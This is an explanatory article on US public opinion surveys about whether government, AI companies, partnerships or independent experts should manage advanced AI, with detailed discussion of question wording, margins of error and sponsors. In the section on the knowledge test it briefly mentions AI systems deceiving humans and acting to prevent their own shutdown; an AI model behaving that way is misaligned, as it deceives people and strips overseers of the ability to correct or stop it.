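# Public trust in government and technology companies to manage advanced AI

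## What do surveys mean by trusting someone to manage AI?

Surveys of public trust in the management of artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who they want to control the most capable systems. The usual options are the national government, the military, international bodies and the AI companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the surveys are from the United States and date from 2025 and 2026.

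Public trust in those who manage AI now matters politically. Early in 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, fell out with Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the conflict made people ask when a government would consider an AI company too important to leave in private hands. Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed that the public own half the stock of the large AI companies. Campaigners quote polls on such proposals, and the polls seem to contradict one another, in large part because pollsters ask different questions.

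### Five different jobs

Pollsters use words such as "manage", "oversee" and "control" for at least five jobs. The table gives a sample question for each job and shows how one imagined person might answer it.

| The job | Sample question | One person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI | Who should set the safety rules for AI? | Government |
| Developing it responsibly | Who is better able to build AI with care? | Companies |
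| Operating the most capable systems | Who should run these systems from day to day? | Companies |
| Having the last word | If a company thinks its model safe and the government disagrees, who decides? | Government |
| Owning the companies | Who should own the firms that build AI? | Private investors |

These answers are consistent. The person may believe that engineers at AI companies understand their systems better than civil servants do, but also that they have commercial reasons to hurry, so someone outside the company should be able to stop them. Similarly, airlines own and fly their aircraft, but a public agency can ground them.

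Published surveys cover different jobs and sometimes combine them in one question. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports confidence in the government to regulate AI and in companies to develop and use it responsibly, so the two figures differ in the job as well as the institution. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced systems. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, commissioned a poll of Democratic voters on "public ownership and operation" of AI, which it presents in *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). That phrase joins two jobs, so a voter who wanted the state to own the shares but leave the engineers in charge could not answer accurately.

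Wanting rules also differs from trusting whoever makes them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how strongly people in seven countries agreed that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents' trust in government did not predict their answers. High support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that people trust the regulator.

### Nationalization and its milder relatives

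Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or operating control of an AI company, with or without the company's consent. The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as the most extreme in a range of government controls. Four of the milder ones often appear in polls and in arguments about them.

Under licensing, a company stays private but needs government permission to build or run its most capable systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes some proposals in which only certified national centres could train or deploy such systems, with monitoring like that of nuclear facilities. A 2026 executive order from the Trump administration rejects licensing and instead invites companies to give the government early access to new models for 30 days, according to The Cairo Review.

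Under compelled access, the state forces a company to let it use an AI system on the state's terms, but the company stays private. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic came close to this. jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic change its terms of service. In the end, it designated the company a supply chain risk.

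A government has a public equity stake when it or a public fund owns shares in a company, whether or not it runs the company. The Trump administration has taken such stakes or "golden shares" (shares with special rights) in a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. R Street, a think tank that opposes all these measures, calls equity stakes "soft" nationalization and outright ownership "hard". The distinction can be unclear in practice. In one of R Street's examples, the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, so it had a say in operations with a holding far short of ownership.

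In a public-private partnership, government and industry run the systems together, and ownership doesn't have to change. Sargent and colleagues describe consortia in which technology companies, universities and public laboratories would operate powerful models under shared security rules.

People who quote polls often substitute one of these for another. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked US adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". In one version of the question, 69% were in favour. Stanciuc (2026) reported this under the headline *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, though the line beneath it gave the 50% figure. The People's Policy Project cited the same question as support for partial nationalization. Verasight had asked about a public equity stake without specifying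 whether the fund would vote its shares or have any influence over what the companies build, so a respondent could have said yes while thinking only of a dividend.

### Types of question

In a trust rating, respondents say how much they trust each institution separately, so several can score high or low. In a forced choice, they must pick one institution or answer over the others. The two methods can give results that look incompatible. Suppose 100 people all have little confidence in either the government or the companies, but 65 of them trust the companies slightly less. A poll using trust ratings would find that nobody has much confidence in the government, while one using a forced choice would find that 65% prefer it. Both findings are correct, but neither can be inferred from the other.

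When respondents must choose from a list, their answers depend heavily on the options offered. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2002 experiment in which Pew asked half its respondents whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Similarly, a question about AI that offers "the government" as an option may draw different answers from one that offers a named agency. Results also depend on whether respondents can choose a combination. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the most common answer to who should manage AI was companies and government together, which a choice between the two would have excluded.

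Some surveys also offer a non-committal answer, such as "not sure", "none of the above" or "not familiar enough", which can greatly change the apparent result. Verasight asked 1,690 people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a particular model was safe. The model was apparently Anthropic's Fable 5, to which the government had temporarily restricted access. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Among those who chose a side, the government led by 68% to 32%. When Verasight asked the same people who should have the final say in safety disputes more generally, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Verasight also asked them whether the federal government should have authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 81% said yes. That question listed no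 non-committal answer, and its wording presented the risk as already established.

Pollsters measure the effect of wording with split-sample experiments, in which they show different wordings to randomly chosen groups. Because the groups are random, a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the wording. In January 2003 Pew Research Center found 68% in favour of military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% among people whose question also mentioned thousands of possible US casualties. In Verasight's question about the stock transfer, half the sample read that Sanders had proposed it and the other half read only "a Senator". The 69% comes from the half that did not see his name, and support was 64% among those who did.

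### Opinions on a little-known subject

Wording matters most when people have no settled view. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked Americans about made-up public affairs issues. A substantial number gave an opinion anyway, and the researchers attributed much of this to the pressure to answer and to how interviewers handled "don't know". The Huffington Post reported that across a series of such surveys, 20 to 40% of respondents offered views on fictitious or unknown laws. People who know nothing about a law can still take a cue from the name attached to it. When The Huffington Post and the pollster YouGov asked about a non-existent "Public Affairs Act" and the president's supposed position on it, Republicans were more than ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree with him.

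Learning about politics may not stop people from judging policies that don't exist. In a British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, people who reported more interest in politics were more likely to do so.

In early 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). But only 51% of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, Anthropic's main product, so many people who are asked to choose between Anthropic and the government are comparing a name they do not recognise with a familiar institution. People may also mean different things by "AI". In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans evenly divided over whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while in a Pew survey 50% were concerned and 10% excited. The questions differ, which could explain some of the gap, but secondraven, in *What Do People Really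 Think About AI?*, repeated one of the polls and traced the disagreement to what respondents took "AI" to be.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is how far a survey figure is likely to be from the true value because of chance in drawing the sample. For a simple random sample, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number interviewed. The factor 1.96 makes the range on either side of the figure wide enough to include the true value in about 95 of 100 such surveys.

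If 50% of 1,000 surveyed adults say they trust the government to regulate AI, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between about 47% and 53%. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say they trust the government and n is the number of people surveyed. With 2,000 people, it would shrink only to 2.2 points.

The margin of error for the gap between two answers in one poll is about twice the margin for a single answer, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, so in a sample of 1,000 a lead of 46% to 42% could be due to chance. The margin is also larger for subgroups, which matters when comparing parties or age groups. A group of 200 within that sample has a margin of 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association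 for Public Opinion Research.

Weighting widens the margin of error further. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice. This corrects the proportions but also doubles the effect of any oddity in that small group. The extra uncertainty is called the design effect. Verasight's 1,690 respondents would give a margin of 2.4 points under the simple formula, but the firm reports 2.8 after weighting, which is the precision of a simple random sample of about 1,200. Langer Research warns that many published polls leave out the design effect and so look more precise than they are.

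Sanders's proposal seemed to lose five points of support with his name attached, but the drop is hard to interpret because chance could just about account for it. Each half of Verasight's sample had about 845 people, so the margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 4.5 points under the simple formula and a little over 5 with the design effect.

The formula also assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection. Verasight recruits some of its panel through random address sampling and some through online targeting, so its margin of error is approximate. Margins of error also don't account for errors caused by badly worded questions.

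### Who commissions the polls

Independent centres such as Pew and Gallup run surveys on AI, as do news organisations. CBS News worked with YouGov on its September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, and Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly direct its surveys. Campaign groups, industry-backed institutes and AI companies also pay for polls. AAPOR's *A Journalist’s Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys* advises reporters to find out who paid for a poll and whether the sponsor has a stake in the result. It also says that a question that gives a reason for one answer should give a reason for the other.

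A survey's sponsor can influence the result through the wording of the questions. "Should the government seize private AI companies?" and "Should the public share in the wealth that AI creates?" could both introduce the same transfer of stock, but they would probably draw different answers. Blue Rose Research found 64% agreement with a message about an economy "already rigged for the elite". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the message presented the rigging as a fact. ITIF has its own positions in the debate over AI, but anyone can check the wording, and research on surveys supports part of the objection. According to Pew Research Center, less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so Pew prefers to have respondents choose between two opposing statements.

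Sponsors also choose what to ask and how to summarize the answers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) leads with the finding that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which few people would oppose in the abstract. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) draws on many polls to claim that voters back "aggressive regulation or prohibition", but those two policies have very different levels of support. CBS News found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Fathom's *AI Governance* argues that standard polls bring out easy agreement on matters such as child safety, so Fathom's latest survey asked people what they would give up to get the AI future they prefer.

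## Do Americans trust the government or the companies more?

Americans have little trust in either the federal government or AI companies to manage AI, and which they trust more depends on the question. When people rate each one separately, they usually rate the companies slightly higher. When asked to choose one to set safety standards or settle a dispute, they favor the government by a wide margin. One possible explanation, which the surveys only partly support, is that people doubt the government's competence but still prefer its authority to that of the companies.

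### Ratings with the companies ahead

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The government figure had risen from 62% in 2024, and the company figure had not changed. Opinion shifted more among Republicans and Democrats than these totals show, and in opposite directions.

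The eight-point gap in Pew's survey is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But it doesn't show which institution people would choose if they had to pick one, because many distrust both. Since 67% lack confidence in the government and 59% lack confidence in the companies, at least 26% must lack confidence in both, and the share could be as high as 59%. If it were 40%, then 27% would distrust only the government, 19% only the companies and 14% neither. The 27% would presumably pick the companies and the 19% the government. The other 54% would have no obvious favourite, and the government would come out ahead if about six in ten of them chose it.

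Respondents also judged the government on "effective" regulation and companies on "responsible" development, so they could doubt officials they considered honest but slow, or engineers they considered brilliant but greedy.

The think tank Fathom promotes independent verification of AI systems. Its report *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) surveyed 2,036 people on how much they trusted each of several institutions to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Half trusted "technology companies that are developing AI" a lot or some, compared with 44% for state agencies and 42% for federal agencies. Democrats, Republicans and independents all trusted the companies more than federal agencies.

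Elected officials in Washington did worse, at 35%. The summary of Fathom's report describes this figure as trust in "the federal government", which makes the companies' lead look like 15 points, although they lead federal agencies by 8. Trust in "the government" can therefore depend on whether people think of a regulator or of Congress.

In spring 2026, Fathom found that 61% of respondents trusted technology companies to govern AI, 51% trusted federal agencies and 37% trusted elected officials. The order was the same as before, but trust in the companies had risen by 11 points and trust in federal agencies by 9, after almost no change in either between 2024 and 2025. Pew, by contrast, found more distrust of the government in February 2026 than in 2024. A change in Fathom's sample or questionnaire is at least as likely as a change in opinion to have caused such large increases for two rival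 institutions within months, so its ranking is more reliable than its percentages.

Two other polls put the companies ahead. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14, higher than the federal government. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, and 51% thought the federal government should. The three-point gap is small enough to be chance. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, because people may mean that a company should answer for the damage.

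### A rating with the companies last

Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, for a series it calls the Anthropic Public Record. One question was about whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Trusted to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
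| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The margin of error is 0.6 points, so the companies' last place isn't due to chance. The federal government has a five-point lead, but four in five respondents did not say they trusted it.

Only about two months earlier, Fathom had found that 50% trusted the companies. Several differences between the surveys could have contributed to the gap, including how strictly each counted trust. Fathom combined people who trusted an institution "a lot" with those who trusted it "some". Counting only "a lot" would have given the companies 20% and federal agencies 14%. Those levels are close to Anthropic's, but the companies would still be ahead, so stricter counting cannot explain why the order changed.

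Anthropic's survey also asked about "AI companies", whereas Fathom's asked about technology companies developing AI. Anthropic's wording probably didn't lower trust in the companies much, since Morning Consult found AI companies slightly more trusted than large tech companies (net trust of −14 against −18). Both organisations included people with no opinion when calculating percentages, so the treatment of those people doesn't explain the difference between the results.

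The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the polls asked about different tasks. Fathom asked about putting guardrails on AI products, and a respondent could trust an AI company to do that because it is in a good position to control its own products. "Making decisions about how AI is developed and used" is a much broader power. It covers whether a school should use AI or an employer should replace its staff with it, and people who are happy with a company's safety features may not want it to make those decisions. No one has tested this explanation in a split-sample experiment, so it remains an inference.

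The results suit Anthropic, which advocates mandatory independent testing of the most capable models and government power to block dangerous ones. Otherwise, the company had no obvious interest in finding that people distrust AI companies.

### Choosing between the two

In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 30% of people chose the government as the judge of a particular model's safety, while 14% chose Anthropic. For the final say in safety disputes generally, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies.

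The first of these questions concerned a real dispute, which Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes as a battle between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. This description matches the events of June 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, eleven days after Verasight finished its interviews.

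Some respondents may have been thinking of Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Department of War, when the company wanted to limit what the government did with AI. In June, the government wanted to limit who could use Anthropic's AI. A cautious person might have sided with the company in the earlier dispute and with the government in June.

The subject of the June dispute also favored the government, because keeping sensitive technology from foreigners is a traditional job of the state. Many people would defer to officials on that even if they doubted that officials could assess a model's medical advice. The result is therefore weak evidence about whom Americans consider the better judge of AI safety in general.

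Verasight's question about who should have the final say is better evidence, because respondents could answer it without knowing about any particular case. Its wording, if anything, favoured the companies, because the answer that gave them the final say included a reason ("they understand the technology better than regulators") and the answer for the government did not. Democrats and Republicans chose the government in almost equal numbers.

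A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution about AI, had asked 1,007 likely voters who should lead on safety standards. The question, published in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), first gave an argument for each side, saying that companies understand the technology best but that the risks could affect the public and national security. Of the respondents, 62% chose the government, 24% chose companies and 14% were not sure. In the same survey, 65% wanted to require companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while 22% wanted this to be voluntary.

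AIPI's wording probably raised the government's score. Under the company-led option, companies would both write the standards and evaluate "whether they are meeting those standards". People who wanted companies to write the standards and an outside auditor to check compliance had no suitable answer, and many of them probably chose the government. AIPI also described the government's standards, but not the companies', as "clear".

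Excluding people who were not sure, the government gets 72% in AIPI's question, 77% in Verasight's question on the final say, and 68% in the question about Anthropic's model. So among Americans who chose, about seven in ten or more chose the government in all three questions, despite quite different wording. The share who were not sure varied more, which makes AIPI's 62% and Verasight's 49% look further apart than they are.

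The same preference appeared in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 voters for AIPI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In the same poll, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never a fair comparison because the first measured distrust of particular people and the second measured support for an institution that did not exist.

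When CBS News and YouGov asked in September 2026 who should manage AI, the most popular answer was companies and government together. People tended not to think that AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. But support for joint management does not necessarily mean confidence that it would work. When Fathom asked in 2025 whether government and tech companies could work together on guardrails, only 43% were confident that they could, and 47% were not.

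The first row of the table shows levels of distrust, so the institution with the lower figure did better. Fathom's government figure is for federal agencies.

| Survey | Question | Government | Companies | Not sure or not familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence to regulate AI effectively (government) or develop and use it responsibly (companies) | 67% | 59% | – |
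| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Trusted to ensure proper guardrails | 42% | 50% | 8% for each |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Trusted to govern AI | 51% | 61% | – |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trusted to make decisions about AI | 20% | 15% | – |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Trusted more to judge whether a model is safe | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should have the final say in disputes | 49% | 15% | 35% |
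| AIPI, June 2026 | Should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

### Doubting the government but wanting it in charge

People can think an institution would do a job badly and still think the job belongs to it. Many citizens complain about the courts, for example, but few would let the richer party decide a lawsuit. If Americans think about AI this way, surveys should find that they expect the companies to perform better than the government but want the government to make the decisions, and that the same people hold both views.

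The results mostly fit the idea that trust depends on the job. The companies lead in Pew's question about effective regulation and responsible development, and in Morning Consult's about responsible use. The government leads in Verasight's question about the final say and AIPI's about standards. Anthropic's survey is especially useful because it asked about a list of institutions, as Fathom's did, but about making decisions. The government led the companies in that survey, which suggests that the job matters and that the government can lead even when respondents aren't forced to choose between the two.

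Anthropic's survey also provides some of the best evidence that people can want the government involved in AI without trusting it. While 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it, so at least 51% wanted government involvement without expressing that trust. Adding those who trusted state or local government brings the total to at most 39%, so at least 32% wanted government involvement without expressing trust in any level of government.

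Many of the 71% who wanted the government "involved" may have wanted it to do rather little, however. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, a majority favoured more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety.

Trust in AI companies doesn't seem to reduce demand for government involvement either. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same as everyone else. They also trusted every other institution more, so they may be more trusting in general.

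When Fathom asked respondents in spring 2026 to choose between competing principles, they preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%, and public AI infrastructure to private companies by 50% to 37%. In the same survey, technology companies had a higher trust rating than federal agencies, so some respondents must have rated the companies well without wanting to leave the decisions to them. But "shared decision-making" is not the same as government authority, and respondents could have been thinking of experts or the public.

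Fathom's focus groups with voters in California and Ohio suggest why people might separate the two questions. Participants who criticised the government questioned its ability. One said that "our legislators aren't AI experts", and another called the federal government "very slow". The complaint about companies concerned their motives, with one participant calling money "a huge driving force". Four small groups cannot show how common these views are, and Fathom chose which remarks to publish.

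Larger surveys also find that many Americans suspect the companies' motives. Verasight asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. CBS News (2026) and YouGov found in May that 78% of adults believed AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But 71% believed the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people believed both.

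### Findings that do not fit

Respondents to Verasight's survey favored the government over Anthropic by two to one to judge whether a model is safe. That is largely a question of competence, so the company should have done better if people mainly doubt the government's ability. Respondents may have answered who *should* judge the model, or they may have reacted to Anthropic in particular. They may also think a company cannot judge its own product honestly, however skilled it is.

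Fathom's 2025 question poses the opposite problem for the theory. Ensuring that AI has "proper guardrails" sounds like a regulator's job, so people who prefer the government's authority should want the government to do it, but the companies came out ahead. Perhaps respondents thought the question was about who would build the guardrails rather than who would require them. That reading would make the result consistent with the theory, but almost any theory can be made to fit if one chooses how to read each question after seeing the results.

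The evidence that people doubt the government's competence is also less clear than it seems. In its May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News asked whether US government policy would "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Two-thirds thought it would not (47% said "probably" and 20% "certainly"), while 6% thought it certainly would. Respondents could not choose "not sure". CBS News did not ask a matching question about company policy, so the result can't show which institution people trust more.

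People could doubt government policy because they think officials are incapable or won't try. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% thought it had done too much. Someone who thinks the government has done too little can have low confidence in it for not using the authority it has, and still want it to have more. Pew's phrase "regulate use of AI effectively" covers both doubts, since a government that never tries to regulate also fails to regulate effectively.

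People who say they distrust the government may not mean the institution itself. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. But only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said that neither party could handle it well. The poll did not ask about regulators, courts or government scientists. The results are consistent with people wanting government control of AI while disliking the politicians who currently run the government.

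### The preference for an outside check

Support for the government in a forced choice may partly reflect the belief that no company should judge its own products. People can believe this without thinking highly of the government. That would explain why the government does well when the companies are the only alternative, but gets only 20% when people can also rate independent experts.

Verasight's results fit this explanation. In its sample, 89% supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, while 81% supported letting the federal government block a system that posed a risk. The eight-point gap may have more to do with the severity of the policies than with who carries them out, since a review is milder than a ban. Still, a large majority accepted an outside check that did not require trust in federal officials.

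A split-sample experiment could help distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters could ask one random group whether the government or an AI company is better able to detect a dangerous model, and ask another which of the two should have the power to stop its release. They could ask other groups the same questions with an independent laboratory in place of the government. If people judge competence and authority separately, the government should do much better on the second question than on the first. If people mainly want an outside check, the laboratory should do at least as well as the government on both.

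Americans' preference for government authority also seems to cover oversight of the companies but not the government's own use of AI. In the Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But when the Rainey Center asked about large federal contracts with tech companies to use AI in areas such as law enforcement and immigration, more voters disapproved than approved of every use it tested.

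## Whom do people choose when there are more than two options?

When Americans can choose from a longer list, many choose neither the federal government nor the AI companies. They prefer partnerships, scientific organisations or independent experts, and a large group chooses nobody. Support for outsiders is firm when they would test AI systems, but it weakens when the United States would have to give up some control.

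### Partnerships ahead of single institutions

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults through the American Life Panel, a pool of respondents that RAND maintains. Their main question was whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems as these are developed. Respondents picked one of seven answers, which appeared in random order: the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

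"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. The study's text doesn't give percentages for these answers, but the results imply that at least about a fifth of respondents chose "none of the above". If only 18% had chosen it, the two partnerships could have had at most 36% together, which is less than half of the remaining 82% (41%).

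The question's wording may explain some of the partnerships' lead. "Manage and operate" covers two jobs, and people who wanted a company's engineers to run the systems under government supervision could say so only by choosing the public-private partnership. But shared management was also the most popular answer in the CBS News poll of September 2026.

Support for a "multinational partnership" is harder to interpret. Sargent and colleagues discuss arrangements such as an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a jointly funded research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but respondents were given only the label. Some may have pictured the United Nations, others a group of allied countries, and others a group of multinational companies.

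### Rivalry with China and the demand for oversight

Sargent and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to people's answers while holding the other factors constant. They included how important people thought it was to monitor the most capable AI systems and for the US to lead in AI, and how much China leading in AI would concern them. They also included sex, generation and household income. The table shows how two of the attitudes related to the chance of picking each answer instead of "none of the above".

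| Answer | People who thought monitoring more important | People more concerned about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | More likely | No clear difference |
| Public-private partnership | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| US government | More likely | More likely |
| Private firms | Less likely | More likely |
| Foreign government | Less likely | No clear difference |
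| No oversight necessary | Less likely | No clear difference |

Some of these effects are large. According to the regression, someone who rates the importance of monitoring at 10 out of 10 has nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person who rates it at 5, and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. Five extra points of concern about China roughly double the odds of choosing the US government and raise the odds of choosing private firms by about 70%.

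Many Americans see AI as both a contest with China and a hazard. In the survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring at 6 or higher and 72% rated their concern about China at 6 or higher, so at least half of the sample did both. It makes sense that people who see a contest want an American institution in charge, and that people who see a hazard want a supervisor with a wide reach. Concern about China seems to have little to do with AI itself. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which uses the same data, found that people who were more familiar with AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it.

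The regression did not include party, so some of the apparent effect of concern about China could be the effect of being a Republican. This would be the case if Republicans are more worried about China, since the parties also differ on working with other countries. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US group that works on technological competition. In it, 58% of Democrats but 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries.

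### What "none of the above" may mean

The most common answer in the survey was "none of the above." Sargent and colleagues treat it as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one, and conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about who should manage advanced AI. But these respondents may instead have been rejecting every institution listed.

Many of them were probably undecided, since the list had no "not sure" option and few other answers would have suited an undecided person. Undecided people can make up a large share of respondents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 33% of 1,330 adults surveyed in early 2026 were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI.

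In the regression, people who thought US leadership in AI was more important were more likely to choose every other answer over "none of the above", including a foreign government and no oversight. This is more likely to reflect interest in the subject than patriotism, which can hardly explain a preference for a foreign government. People who cared about the subject probably gave a definite answer, while those who didn't chose "none of the above".

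However, lack of interest doesn't fully explain why people chose "none of the above". With the other factors held constant, people who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose "none of the above" than private firms. At least some of them seem to have wanted oversight, but not from private firms.

Distrust of everyone is also common among people who know about AI. In autumn 2025 the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults and tested their knowledge of what AI can already do. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and among those with the highest scores the figure was 26% (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

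Other respondents may have wanted an option that was not on the list. Before asking whom people trusted, Sargent and colleagues asked how important it was to have oversight by "a responsible entity", and gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples. The list of answers to the trust question had no non-profit, university or body of experts. A respondent who liked the idea of a non-profit had to choose a partnership, which might or might not include one, or "none of the above".

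Some people don't want anyone to operate such systems. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises the Bryson Gillette survey, reports that 17% thought nobody should ever develop AI as capable as human experts, and 30% thought the same of AI far beyond human ability. These people could not honestly choose "no oversight necessary", but any institution they picked from the list would be running something they opposed.

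The people who chose "none of the above" probably include some with no opinion and some with strong ones, and the survey can't show how many there are of each. This matters to anyone who wants to set up a partnership between the government and companies, because undecided people might come to support one as they learn more, but people who distrust both have little reason to trust them together. A follow-up question to those who chose "none of the above" would have separated the two groups.

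### How the list affects the winner

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, published a survey that offered scientists as an option. Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI", once about AI at the level of human experts and once about superhuman AI. The three most popular answers both times were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth.

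The Future of Life Institute reports that international scientific organisations led national agencies only narrowly, and that about half of adults favoured one of the two scientific options. But the list had only one option for regulators. Separate entries for a technology regulator, a security agency and a consumer protection agency might have produced a large combined total for government instead. The finding that scientists and regulators both ranked above the companies is more reliable.

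The ranking varied with people's scores in the knowledge test. High scorers put international and then independent scientific organisations first, while low scorers put the companies first for both kinds of AI. But the test partly measured whether people had heard of AI's dangers. Two items were about whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who know about such behaviour would be expected to want outsiders in charge. The low scorers' ranking is also uncertain because they made up only 15% of the sample, or about 300 people. People who work in technology or call themselves experts were, like the low scorers, more open to a role for the companies. These results therefore do not establish that people turn against the companies as they learn more about AI.

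A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 offered no scientists at all. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports whom they wanted to oversee AI:

| Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| The tech industry | 28% |
| State governments | 26% |
| Congress | 24% |
| The president | 11% |
| Nobody, because AI should not be regulated | About 10% |

The industry came first, but this is little evidence that people prefer it to government. Its lead over the states is well within the margin of error, and the 61% of voters who chose government were split among three parts of it. Among voters who chose either the industry or government, 69% chose government, which is close to the result when pollsters offer only those two options.

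In the same poll, the states finished ahead of Congress and the president individually but behind the two combined, who had 35%. The federal lead was much larger in an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that offered only two levels of government, with 52% choosing the federal government and 15% the states. Fox's list also had no federal agency, so voters who wanted a specialist regulator but disliked politicians had no obvious federal choice. That may have raised support for the states, the industry or both.

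Fox News asked voters to judge each institution separately in May 2026, and the tech industry and the federal government both scored above 50%. The difference from December doesn't necessarily mean that opinion changed, because voters in May didn't have to choose between the two.

### Independent experts as testers

Americans agree much more about who should test AI systems than about who should make the rules. In Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 72% said that independent experts should conduct safety tests before companies release their systems, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. People could choose more than one answer, and many of those who wanted independent tests also wanted the government or the companies to run their own.

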